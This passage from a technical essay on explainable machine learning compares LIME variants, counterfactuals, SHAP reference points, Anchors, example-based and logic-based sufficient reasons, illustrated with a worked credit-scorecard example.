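| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Sampling at the boundary improved on default LIME by 0.08 to 0.18. Laugel and colleagues claim the same range of gains over the tuned version, but the gains in their own figures are 0.01 to 0.15. A smaller σ closes almost the whole gap on the half-moons but little or none of it on the four real datasets, which supports their claim that the problem is where LIME samples points and not just how it weights them. However, the AUC is undefined for a small sphere around an instance like Ben, because the sphere contains only one label. They recognise that their settings need care when the sphere is too small to reach the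 boundary.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues developed this idea into a method called local decision boundary approximation. It starts with the training cases of the other class that are nearest to the instance. It searches the straight line from the instance to each case by repeated halving until it finds where the label changes, and keeps the nearest of these crossing points. It then varies the features around that point, labels the results with the model and fits a logistic regression to them. The line searches take little computation even when there are many features, whereas filling a sphere evenly, as Laugel and colleagues do, takes a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of features.

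A linear surrogate implies a direction in which to change the instance, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues measured how far an instance has to move in that direction before its label changes. On all four standard datasets, the distance was shorter with their method than with LIME. The gap was largest on a dataset of heart rhythms (1.03 against 2.92), where LIME's direction did not reach the boundary in about 10% of cases. The comparison favours their method because it tunes its sampling to make this distance small, while LIME is designed to fit probabilities.

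They also found that a third method, MAPLE, fitted the model's probabilities better than LIME did on a breast cancer dataset, but that its direction never reached the decision boundary for 29% of cases. A method can therefore fit a model's probabilities closely and still describe poorly where the model's labels change.

The two aims can produce opposite answers. Vlassopoulos and colleagues trained a classifier on 303 records of heart patients and explained its prediction for one patient. The number of major blood vessels recorded for the patient strongly raised the predicted risk in their surrogate and strongly lowered it in LIME's. They point out that both can be correct, because one surrogate describes the boundary and the other describes the probabilities around the patient. But LIME's surrogates accounted for only 46% of the variation in the probabilities on this dataset, so the sign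 in LIME's surrogate may also be wrong. The two methods' results were much closer on average, with distances to the boundary of 1.18 and 1.30.

Images need a different notion of distance, since moving an object slightly changes many pixels without changing what a person sees. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore search in a compressed representation learned by another network, and describe the result with attributes that users have labelled. They tested this on artificial pictures of flowers, whose classes followed two known linear rules. Their coefficients had a similarity of 0.925 with one of the true rules, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.719 for a version of LIME. On photographs of celebrities, both methods revealed that a classifier for smiling women was wrongly sensitive to blur, which can't be shown by highlighting a patch of pixels. However, someone has to label the attributes,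 and the labels can be entangled. For example, if all the men in the labelled photographs have short hair, the attribute "male" will partly mean short hair.

### Curved surrogates

LIME and the two methods that sample at the boundary all fit a flat surface, which can follow a curved boundary only over a short distance. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaced the linear model in LIME with a sum of hinge functions. A hinge function is zero up to some value of a feature and rises in a straight line after that, so a sum of them can bend. They also drew the sample directly from a ball around the instance. They tested this method, HF-LIME, on five datasets with three kinds of model and six values of σ. On average, its typical error in reproducing the model's probabilities was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

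Most of this gain comes from better sampling rather than from the curves. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same kind of sampling with a linear surrogate, and its average error was already 47% below LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% below LEMON's. In the results of Shrestha and colleagues, LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in two settings, both for neural networks, although they write that HF-LIME had the lowest error in all settings. In one of the two, on breast cancer data, the errors were 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for HF-LIME.

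The method samples around the instance, so it has the problem that Laugel and colleagues identified. Shrestha and colleagues tested it only on tabular data. They also assert, without testing this on readers, that hinge functions are about as interpretable as a linear model. Their final explanation adds up the coefficients for each feature, which discards the points where the hinges bend. Suppose a surrogate for another lender's model contains 3 × (income above $80,000, in tens of thousands). The explanation would give income a contribution of 3 for Ana, who earns $50,000, although a small raise would change nothing for her. The reported error applies to the surrogate, and the list of contributions that people read can be less faithful than the surrogate.

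*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives a reason to accept some loss of readability. As the black box became more complex, the fidelity of linear and ordinary tree surrogates fell sharply, and it fell fastest for the linear ones. Neural decision trees, in which the answer to each question is a matter of degree, kept much more of their fidelity. But several paths in these trees contribute to each prediction, so a reader can no longer follow a single path from the first question to the result.

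### Counterfactuals as reports of where the boundary is

A counterfactual explanation describes the boundary without a second model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines it as a statement that the output was p because certain variables had certain values, and would have been p′ if those variables had taken certain other values and everything else had stayed the same. When p and p′ are different labels, the boundary must lie between the original input and the changed one.

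Ana has three counterfactuals that each change one feature. The two already mentioned are no missed payment, which would give her a score of 16, and $25,000 more income, which would give her exactly 15. The third is five more years of credit history, which would also give her 15.

The nearest counterfactual is more informative than the others. Ana is 5 points short, and the squares of the weights add up to 2² + 1² + 6² = 41, so the nearest point on the boundary is

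(5, 6, 1) + (5/41) × (2, 1, −6) ≈ (5.24, 6.12, 0.27).

The closest passing applicant is 5/√41, or about 0.78, units from Ana, so everyone closer to her than that gets the same label as she does. An arbitrary applicant with the other label doesn't guarantee this. For example, the average applicant passes and is about 6.1 units from Ana, but knowing only that, the boundary could be right beside her or six units away.

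The nearest point also shows the boundary's orientation, because the step from Ana to that point is proportional to the weights (2, 1, −6), as are the coefficients of a good linear surrogate. Someone who knows that the boundary is flat could therefore work out the whole plane from this one point. Counterfactuals can help outsiders reconstruct a model in this way.

The guarantee holds only if the search has really found the nearest point. The method proposed in 2017 looks for an x′ that minimises

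λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is a distance, and it raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. With a neural network, the search can stop at a point that is nearer than its immediate neighbours but not the nearest overall. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends several random starts and keeping the best result. That result is still a real counterfactual, but it doesn't prove that every closer case has the original label. The other results needn't go to waste, since a person may find one of them easier to act on.

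### Why the choice of distance matters

Ana's nearest boundary point raises her income by about $2,440. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the scorecard makes the same decisions, but the nearest point raises her income by only about $27. The same change in income now counts for ten times as much distance, so the calculation shifts almost all of the change to the missed payment.

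Neither point describes a possible applicant, because nobody misses a fraction of a payment. If missed payments must be whole numbers, the nearest passing applicant is Ana without the missed payment, (5, 6, 0), whichever unit is used for income. That is useful if the record is wrong. If she did miss the payment, she can't undo it, and the nearest point that keeps it again depends on the unit. For the same model, that point adds $20,000 of income and one year of history when income is in tens of thousands, but about $960 and 4.8 years when income is in thousands.

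*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* contains a similar example with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and LSAT entrance exam score. The aim was to find the smallest change to each student's data that would bring the prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Under ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an LSAT score of 20.6. Grades vary much less than exam scores, so a change of one grade point counted for too little. After adjusting each feature for its spread, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1.

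The paper's recommended measure divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median, and adds up the results. It tends to change few features, and for the same student it left the grade average unchanged and raised the LSAT score to 34.9. But no formula works for every dataset. The scorecard's applicants average half a missed payment each, so at least half have none. Unless exactly half have none and the rest have one each, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero, and the measure divides by zero. The lender would then have to choose another scale for missed payments, the feature with the largest weight.

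A small distance isn't enough to make a counterfactual useful. DeepFool, a method for fooling image classifiers, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Mathematically, this is a search for a nearest counterfactual. People can barely see the changes such methods make, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real ones. The images show where the classifier's boundary is, but they don't give a viewer a reason for the label.

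### Approximations with a stated domain

Defenders of surrogates can answer Rudin's fidelity argument by comparing surrogates with scientific models. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period is inexact for every real swing. Physicists still use it because they know the error is under 1% for swings of up to 20 degrees from the vertical and about 18% at 90 degrees. Similarly, a surrogate that sometimes disagrees with its model can be useful if people know where it disagrees and by how much.

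This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can trust an imperfect explanation, but it commits developers to reporting the errors. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* recommends testing a surrogate on boundary cases and specific groups of inputs, and reviewing it whenever the original model changes. It also favours using an interpretable model in production where one performs well enough. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends that developers define the neighbourhood, report the share of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable, and flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. These proposals are sensible, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* illustrates its approach only with hypothetical cases.

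The comparison with physics has limits. Anyone can measure a pendulum's angle and tell whether the formula applies, and the error grows smoothly with the angle. A surrogate's error is usually an average over sampled points, so the model could differ greatly from the surrogate in one small part of the region without changing the average much. Ana couldn't tell whether she was in that part. The lender could largely solve this by reporting how well the two agree near her. For example, it could report that the surrogate gives her the same label as the model and matches it for 98% of sampled applicants within one unit of her.

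Matching outputs also doesn't show that the surrogate reaches them for the same reasons. The pendulum formula follows from a theory of why pendulums swing, whereas the rule based on district could match the scorecard without using any of the scorecard's features. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* therefore requires independent evidence before anyone treats a surrogate as an account of the world.

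Another objection is that lay people may not understand a surrogate's limits. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* says that local surrogates trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the size of the region they cover, and that nobody had yet studied how to convey their limits to lay people. Counterfactuals avoid the fidelity problem, because the original model itself labels the changed file, but they lack coverage. Ana may know that $25,000 more income would have been enough, but she can't infer that $15,000 more income and three more years of history would also have been enough, with a score of 16.

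## The view that an explanation is about the single instance

On the third view, an explanation is about a single output, and a good one identifies what about this instance led to it. For Ana, that means identifying what in her own file produced a score of 10. A counterfactual doesn't do this, because it describes a different file that would have passed. Someone who holds this view can agree that the scorecard is short and clear and still deny that it explains Ana's refusal, because the same formula applies to everyone, including the applicants who passed.

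Linear models show the difference between the two kinds of account. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) points out that a weight describes how the output varies with a feature for everybody, while the weight multiplied by one applicant's value for that feature is what the feature contributed to that applicant's output. In the scorecard, missed payments have the largest weight, but the largest contribution to Ana's score is the 10 points for her income, which has a weight of only 2.

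### How SHAP divides a score

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the difference between a prediction and some reference value. SHAP computes the list with a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For a model with M features, the share of feature i is

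φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a simple meaning. If someone adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the changes that feature i makes when it joins, the result is φᵢ.

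The order in which features are added matters when they interact, as in the sickness score that Lundberg and Lee showed to people (5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both, 0 for neither). If fever is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 5 (+5), and cough then lowers it to 2 (−3). The other order swaps these figures, so each symptom averages +1.

Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with three properties. They treat the explanation as a small model of its own, which starts from a base value φ₀ and adds φᵢ for each feature that is present:

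- Local accuracy means that when all the instance's features are present, the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output for that instance.
- Missingness means that a feature that is absent from the instance gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

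They show that only one additive attribution, the one Shapley's formula gives, has all three properties. The theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which means someone must first decide how the model should handle absent features. The properties don't determine that decision, and most disputes about SHAP concern it.

Local accuracy is a much weaker requirement than fidelity over a region. The explanation must match the model only at the instance itself, not along the decision boundary. For example, if the lender lowered its pass mark from 15 to 10, Ana would pass, but her score and the average score would stay the same, so every attribution that compares the two would too. The explanation also cannot represent an applicant with nine years of credit history, because each feature is either present with Ana's value or absent. The three features therefore allow only eight combinations.

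In their user study, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in two simple cases, and SHAP matched the answers much better than LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. The sickness score is a weak test because fever and cough are interchangeable in it, so any method that treats them alike and divides exactly 2 points must give each of them 1. In the more informative case, three men jointly earn a dollar for each question the best of them answers correctly. They answer 5, 4 and 0 correctly, and Shapley's formula gives them $3, $2 and nothing. Agreement here is evidence that people find this division natural when asked to divide credit. The study did not test whether a person who has been refused something wants to know how to divide the credit.

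### The reference point and Ana's main reason

To compute v(S) for a model like the scorecard, someone has to put values in place of the absent features. If the features are averaged independently of one another, the formula for a linear model reduces to

attribution = weight × (the instance's value − the average value).

Lundberg and Lee give the base value in this case as the model's constant term, which is a mistake unless every feature averages zero. The scorecard has no constant term, but its average score is 21.

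Ana's attributions depend on whose average the lender uses:

| Reference point | Its score | Income | History | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 21 | −2 | −6 | −3 | −11 |
| Applicants at the pass mark | 15 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Zero for every feature | 0 | +10 | +6 | −6 | +10 |

Ana's short credit history is the main reason for her low score when she is compared with all applicants, but her missed payment is the main reason when she is compared with applicants at the pass mark. The scorecard and Ana's details are the same in both rows, and only the reference point differs. Each row adds up exactly to the difference between her score and the reference score. The choice of reference point matters wherever a lender has to state its main reasons for refusing someone.

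The last row contains the contributions that a reader would get by working through the formula, and they too compare Ana with another applicant, one who has no income, no credit history and no missed payments. Zero isn't a neutral baseline, because the contributions measured against it depend on how the data are recorded. Suppose the lender recorded payments made on time out of four instead of payments missed. The formula would become 2 × income + history + 6 × on time − 24, which gives every applicant the same score as before. But Ana made three payments on time, so against zero that feature would get +18, whereas the missed payment got −6. Against either average it would still get −3. Chen and colleagues give a similar example in which being male gets an attribution of 0 or −10 depending only on which sex the data record as 1. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely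 have a neutral reference point, so there is no obvious replacement for zero.

One response is that the reference point is part of the question being asked. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose it deliberately, not leave it to a software setting. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws some support for this from psychology, citing a review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that didn't happen, which answers the question "Why P rather than Q?"

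On this view, the first two rows of the table explain different things. The first explains why Ana scored 11 points below average, but the average is 6 points above the pass mark, so she needed only 5 more points to pass. The second row better explains why she was refused rather than passed. Even then, the −3 for her missed payment understates what she would gain without it, because it compares her one missed payment with an average of half a missed payment. Removing it would add 6 points, more than the 5 she needed.

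The same effect appears in real credit data. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict defaults on Lending Club loans and explained why it had rejected one high-income borrower, whose predicted risk was 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applications, three of the model's five features (credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income) had attributions of zero to two decimal places. When they compared the borrower with accepted applications only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, together about a third of the difference between the borrower's predicted risk and the average for accepted applications. The number of recently opened accounts was the top reason in both comparisons, so here the choice of reference affected only the lesser reasons.

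In another case, the leading reason changed with the comparison group. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, explained a credit model's prediction for a customer who had defaulted although the model had put the risk near the median. When they compared the customer with all customers or with those who had repaid, monthly income mattered most. When they compared the customer with other defaulters, late payments and the use of revolving credit mattered more, and the attribution for revolving credit changed sign. They recommend the comparison with other defaulters, because the bank wants to know why the model missed the default. This suits the bank, but an applicant asking about a refusal would want a different comparison.

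Woźnica and colleagues also explained a model's estimate of a football goalkeeper's price. His reflexes rating of 82 raised the estimate when he was compared with all players and lowered it when he was compared with the best goalkeepers. Both results are correct, but only the second would help him decide what to practise.

An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose there were only two other applicants, one earning $30,000 and the other $90,000. Ana's income would have an attribution of +4 against the first and −8 against the second, and the average of −2 describes neither comparison well. Merrick and Taly found this in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only about 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with individual reference cases. They recommend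 reporting the spread as well as the average.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The independent averages used for Ana are one way of handling absent features. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using the model's expected output given the values that are present. If income and credit history rise together, knowing Ana's income changes the expected value of her credit history. Lundberg and Lee then suggested assuming independence because these conditional expectations are hard to compute. Chen and colleagues call the two versions conditional and marginal Shapley values.

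The conditional and marginal versions can differ on whether a model uses a feature at all. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. Among its applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly and 10% are women who lift badly. The average output is therefore 0.9, and a man who lifts well gets 1, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to divide between the two features. In the conditional version, learning that he is a man raises the expected output to 1. Learning that he lifts well also raises it to 1, because all the good lifters are men, so each feature gets 0.05. In the marginal version, being a man gets the full 0.1 and lifting well gets nothing.

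The conditional version would badly mislead anyone checking this model for sex discrimination. It could also mislead Ana. If incomes are lower in her neighbourhood, a conditional attribution that included neighbourhood as a feature could attribute part of the shortfall to neighbourhood, which the scorecard doesn't use. In this respect the attribution would be less informative than the formula.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the problem in a linear model trained on 442 diabetes patients. The model did not use seven of its ten features, yet the conditional version gave them nonzero attributions. They also describe the case where a patient's measurements are so precise that nobody else in the data shares any of them. Knowing any one value then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets the whole difference.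 Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same attribution, including those the model does not use. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but someone has to decide how close values must be to count as equal.

The marginal version never credits a feature that the model ignores, but it runs the model on inputs that mix facts about different people. If the model also used age, the marginal version could combine an age of 19 with 20 years of credit history, and nobody knows whether the model's output for such an applicant means anything. The conditional version avoids most impossible mixtures. It measures how much each fact would help someone predict the output, which is useful but doesn't describe how the model computed that output.

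The uniqueness theorem still prevents an arbitrary division once the treatment of absent features is settled, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that these variations make the result "meaningless". But the theorem can't make SHAP the one correct attribution, although people sometimes cite it as though it did.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report that the most important feature can also differ depending on whether one explains a model's probability, its log-odds or its decision to accept or reject. In the scorecard example, Ana's score has attributions of −1, −1 and −3 against the average applicant at the pass mark, with the −3 for her missed payment. If the output is instead the label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a refusal, the attributions are equal. The reference profile scores exactly 15, so changing any one of its three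 features to Ana's value makes it fail. Whichever feature is changed first therefore receives the whole attribution of −1, and averaging over all orders gives each feature −1/3. The missed payment contributes the most to her score but no more than either of the other features to her refusal.

### Anchors

Anchors avoid dividing credit altogether. In *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the researchers who introduced LIME define an anchor as a rule that is true of the instance and under which the model nearly always gives the same label. For Ana, one such rule is:

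If income is at most $50,000, credit history is under 11 years and there is at least one missed payment, the lender refuses.

The best applicant who meets these conditions scores just under 10 + 11 − 6 = 15, so the rule has no exceptions.

A rule like this has a precision, the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the same label as the instance, and a coverage, the share of all cases that meet its conditions. Ana's rule has a precision of 100%. Without the condition on credit history, the rule would be shorter and cover more people, but some of them would pass. If 4% of the people it covered passed, its precision would be 96%, still above the usual minimum of 95%. For any rule with exceptions, precision depends on which cases one counts, just as a surrogate's fidelity does.

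The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it draws altered cases that meet the conditions, runs the model on them and estimates the precision of each candidate rule, taking more samples where the candidates are hard to tell apart. It keeps several promising rules (ten in the published experiments) in case the best first condition leads to a poor rule. Sampling can't prove that a rule reaches 95% precision, so the method only requires this with high probability. Among the rules that qualify, it chooses the one with the most coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) still uses this definition of the best anchor.

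The software doesn't quite follow the definition. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation looks for the shortest rule, because shorter rules tend to cover more. But several rules can be equally short. "Income at most $70,000, history under 7 years and at least one missed payment" is also true of Ana, also guarantees a refusal, and is exactly as long as the first rule. If applicants with a missed payment were spread evenly over the possible incomes and histories, the first rule would cover about 23% of them and the second about 20%. A lender could give Ana either rule, and she might draw different conclusions from each about whether her income or her credit history was the bigger obstacle.

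Anchors can reveal a lot about a model that nobody could read. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, for an ensemble of 400 trees that predicted bad loans, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for a prediction of "bad". For scores between 649 and 699, the loan amount also mattered. For another ensemble, which predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor included being male and black. Such an anchor is direct evidence of how the model behaves on a group of cases, although its precision alone doesn't show that each condition in the rule is needed.

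Anchors are precise but have limited coverage. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, the average anchor had a precision between 93.4% and 99.7% on new cases but applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of them. For one of the ensembles, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half of the cases. An anchor gives no information about cases outside its conditions. An applicant with $60,000, six years of credit history and one missed payment scores 12 and is also refused, but no one could tell this from Ana's first rule.

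Anchors are least helpful near the decision boundary, where people may have the most reason to ask for an explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000 a year. His anchor had nine conditions, out of only twelve features, and told a reader little except that almost any change could reverse the prediction. They suggest that LIME may be preferable near the boundary. On the scorecard, two conditions are enough for Ben because he is much farther from the boundary than Ana. Anyone with an income of at most $30,000 and at least two missed payments scores no more than 6 + 20 − 12 = 14.

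Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, add two criticisms of Anchors and similar methods. These methods rely on random samples, so they can give different rules for the same instance from one run to the next. They also produce needlessly complicated rules when the boundary is a sloping line, because each condition tests a single feature. Bobek and Nalepa were promoting a rival method, but their second point is sound, and small decision trees copy the scorecard poorly for the same reason.

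### Explaining by example

An explanation can also consist of other cases. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, survey methods that pick these cases from the training data, which they say guarantees that the examples are realistic and avoids using a second model to explain the first.

The simplest method is to show similar cases. The lender could tell Ana that it also refused applicants with (5, 7, 1) and (4, 6, 1). This may reassure her that the lender treats similar people alike, but she still won't know which similarity counted, because both applicants had a missed payment, a modest income and a short credit history. An applicant with (5, 6, 0), who passed, would be a more useful example because that file differs from hers in only one respect. Poché and colleagues make the same point with two red, round objects. A person may think the model matched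 them by colour when it used shape.

Finding similar cases also requires a way to measure similarity. Distance between the raw features describes the data more than the model, since two applicants can be close together but get different labels. Researchers therefore often weight the features by how much the model relies on them, or measure distance inside the model, for example between the numbers a neural network computes just before its output. Poché and colleagues doubt that these measures reflect a model's workings any better than attributions do, and they find no agreement on which measure is best. If the training data are sparse, even the most similar case may not be very similar.

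Prototypes are typical members of a class. For the scorecard, a prototype of the refused applicants would be a real person with a common combination of features, whereas the averages used above don't describe any real applicant. Most methods choose prototypes without using the model, so the prototypes summarise the data and explain the model only if it has learned the same groups. The bird classifier that Rudin describes is an exception, because it compares inputs with prototypes as part of its calculation.

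Influential training points are the past cases that had the most effect on the model. The basic idea is to ask how the model would change if someone retrained it without a given case. Suppose the lender had fitted the scorecard to repayment records, and one borrower with 19 years of credit history and no missed payments had defaulted. Removing this borrower might raise the weight on history from 1 to 1.2, and Ana would then score 11.2. The borrower doesn't resemble Ana at all, but still affected her score. Influence therefore explains how the scorecard got its weights, which neither the formula nor an attribution can show. This is useful for finding bad data, but it doesn't help Ana see how the scorecard's actual weights turned her file into a score of 10.

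### When the stored cases are the model

In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, examples determine a decision as well as illustrate it. The classifier stores its training cases and labels a new instance by finding the k stored cases closest to it and taking their majority label. The stored cases, the distance measure and k are the whole model. The k neighbours and their labels therefore give a perfectly accurate account of a decision, and textbooks often treat these classifiers as interpretable for that reason. They seem as good an example as any of Lundberg and Lee's claim that a simple model is its own best explanation.

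In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) argue that nearest neighbours are a poor explanation when each case has hundreds or thousands of features, because a reader can't tell which features made the cases close.

With three features, a reader can still work out how much each one contributed to a decision. Suppose another lender uses a single nearest neighbour and has two stored cases, a refused applicant with (5, 7, 1) and a passing one with (7, 9, 0). Ana's squared distance from the first is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and from the second it is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so this lender refuses her too. Credit history accounts for 8 of the difference of 13, income for 4 and the missed payment for only 1. Someone who only looked at the two stored cases might well have guessed that the missed payment was decisive, since Ana and the refused applicant each have one and the passing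 applicant has none.

With a thousand features, the same subtraction gives a thousand numbers. Barceló and colleagues use a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 9s in images of 784 pixels. It correctly labels one image as a 4 because the nearest stored image is a 4, but two similar pictures side by side don't show what separates this 4 from a 9. The closest image that the classifier would label as a 9 differs in 13 pixels, which correspond to recognisable differences between the shapes of the digits. Those pixels explain the label much better than the nearest stored image does, and a person couldn't find them by looking at the stored images.

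The closest case with a different label can also be hard to compute. With ordinary straight-line distance and a fixed k, an algorithm can find it in a time that grows moderately with the size of the data. If the distance is instead the sum of the differences in each feature, or the number of pixels that differ, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. General-purpose solvers still found the case in under two minutes when k = 1, with hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases. The difficulty therefore doesn't rule out such explanations in practice, but someone who has the complete model may still need a substantial calculation to answer a question about one instance.

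### One instance beside a curved boundary

On a flat boundary, the views can look closer than they are, because the scorecard's weights give the gradient, the direction to the nearest boundary point and the multipliers in the attributions all at once. A curved boundary separates them. Consider a model with two features and the formula

score = 4 − x₁² − x₂,

where a positive score puts an instance in the positive class. The instance is (0, 0), which scores 4. Suppose that the features are independent in the population, that x₁ averages 0, that x₁² averages 1 and that x₂ averages 1.

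| Method | x₁ | x₂ | The question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the instance | 0 | −1 | How would the score respond to a very small change? |
| Step to the nearest boundary point | ±1.87 | 0.5 | What is the smallest change that would switch the class? |
| SHAP | +1 | +1 | Why is the score 4, when the average is 2? |
| An anchor | between −1 and 1 | under 3 | Within what limits is the class certain to stay the same? |

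The gradient of the formula is (−2x₁, −1), which is (0, −1) at the instance, so x₁ appears irrelevant. A linear surrogate fitted to the scores in a circle around the instance would also give x₁ a weight of zero, however large the circle, because moving left changes the score by the same amount as moving right.

Yet changing x₁ alone reaches the boundary after 2 units, compared with 4 for x₂. The nearest boundary points are (1.87, 0.5) and (−1.87, 0.5), about 1.94 units away, and moving to either changes x₁ by 3.74 times as much as x₂. The direction perpendicular to the boundary at those points has the same ratio. Someone who used the gradient to decide which feature to keep steady would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

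SHAP gives the two features equal credit. The average score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so there are 2 points to divide. The term −x₁² is 0 for this instance and −1 on average, so x₁ gets an attribution of +1. The term −x₂ gives x₂ the same. So x₁ gets credit because its value of 0 is the best possible one, even though a small change in it would barely change the score.

This result depends on comparing the instance with the whole population. If the reference is the single average point, (0, 1), the instance has the average value of x₁, so x₁'s attribution falls to 0. The attribution of x₂ stays at +1, and the base value rises from 2 to 3. The choice between these two kinds of reference therefore determines whether x₁ appears to have contributed anything. For the scorecard, both give the same attributions because the formula is linear.

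## The view that even a simple model leaves its decisions unexplained

Anyone with the scorecard can confirm that the lender should refuse Ben. Finding out which of his three figures were enough for the refusal takes more work, and the formula doesn't show which. Researchers in logic-based explainability, who use automated reasoning to prove statements about models, think this gap means that even readable models need explaining. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, lists the belief that an interpretable model is its own explanation as the first of three myths about explainable AI. He wants an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that if any fact were removed, the rest would no longer guarantee the same label.

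### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of the instance's feature values that fixes the label whatever the other features are. For a model f and an instance v, the values of a set of features S fix the label if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has v's values on the features in S.

The set is minimal if it stops fixing the label as soon as anyone removes a feature from it.

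A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change, with the rest held fixed, can alter the label. Changing a set of features T can alter the label if

f(x) ≠ f(v) for at least one input x that has v's values on every feature outside T.

A contrastive explanation identifies which features to change, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends both definitions to models that output a number by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

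For a refused applicant, both kinds of explanation follow from how many points the applicant is short of the pass mark and how many points each feature could add at its most favourable value. Those values are an income of $120,000, 20 years of credit history and no missed payments.

| | Points short | Income could add | History could add | Missed payments could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
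| Ben | 25 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Each of Ana's features could add at least 5 points on its own. If one is left open, she might pass, so her only sufficient reason is all three values together. She has three contrastive explanations, each consisting of a single feature.

Ben needs 25 more points to be accepted. Changing one value would add only 18, but changing any two would add 36. Fixing any two of his values therefore guarantees a refusal, but fixing only one does not. This gives him three sufficient reasons: income and history, income and missed payments, and history and missed payments. The same three pairs are his contrastive explanations.

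Neither result is obvious from the formula. Even with a perfect payment record, Ben would have scored only 8 and still have been refused. But someone who noticed that missed payments took 18 points off his score might well conclude that they were the reason for his refusal.

The sufficient reasons and the contrastive explanations determine each other. If a set of fixed values included none of the features in some contrastive explanation, changing those features could alter the label, so the fixed values would not be sufficient. Every sufficient reason must therefore share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) set out the full result that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

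Ana's three contrastive explanations have one feature each, so a set that intersects all of them must contain all three features. For Ben, any two features intersect all three pairs, but a single feature misses the pair of the other two. So anyone with the complete list of one kind of explanation can work out the other without running the model again. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone can alter the label. This is true of all of Ana's features and none of Ben's.

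Unlike SHAP, sufficient reasons don't need a reference point, but they depend on the range of values that each feature can take. If the lender allowed for up to 30 years of credit history, history could add 28 points to Ben's score, enough by itself to get him approved. His income and missed payments would then no longer guarantee a refusal, and both of his remaining sufficient reasons would include his credit history, even though the formula and his file were unchanged. Ranges that allow for impossible applicants can make reasons longer than necessary. The method of Izza and colleagues lets a user exclude such cases with additional rules, but someone has to know those rules.

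### A path of three tests and a reason of one

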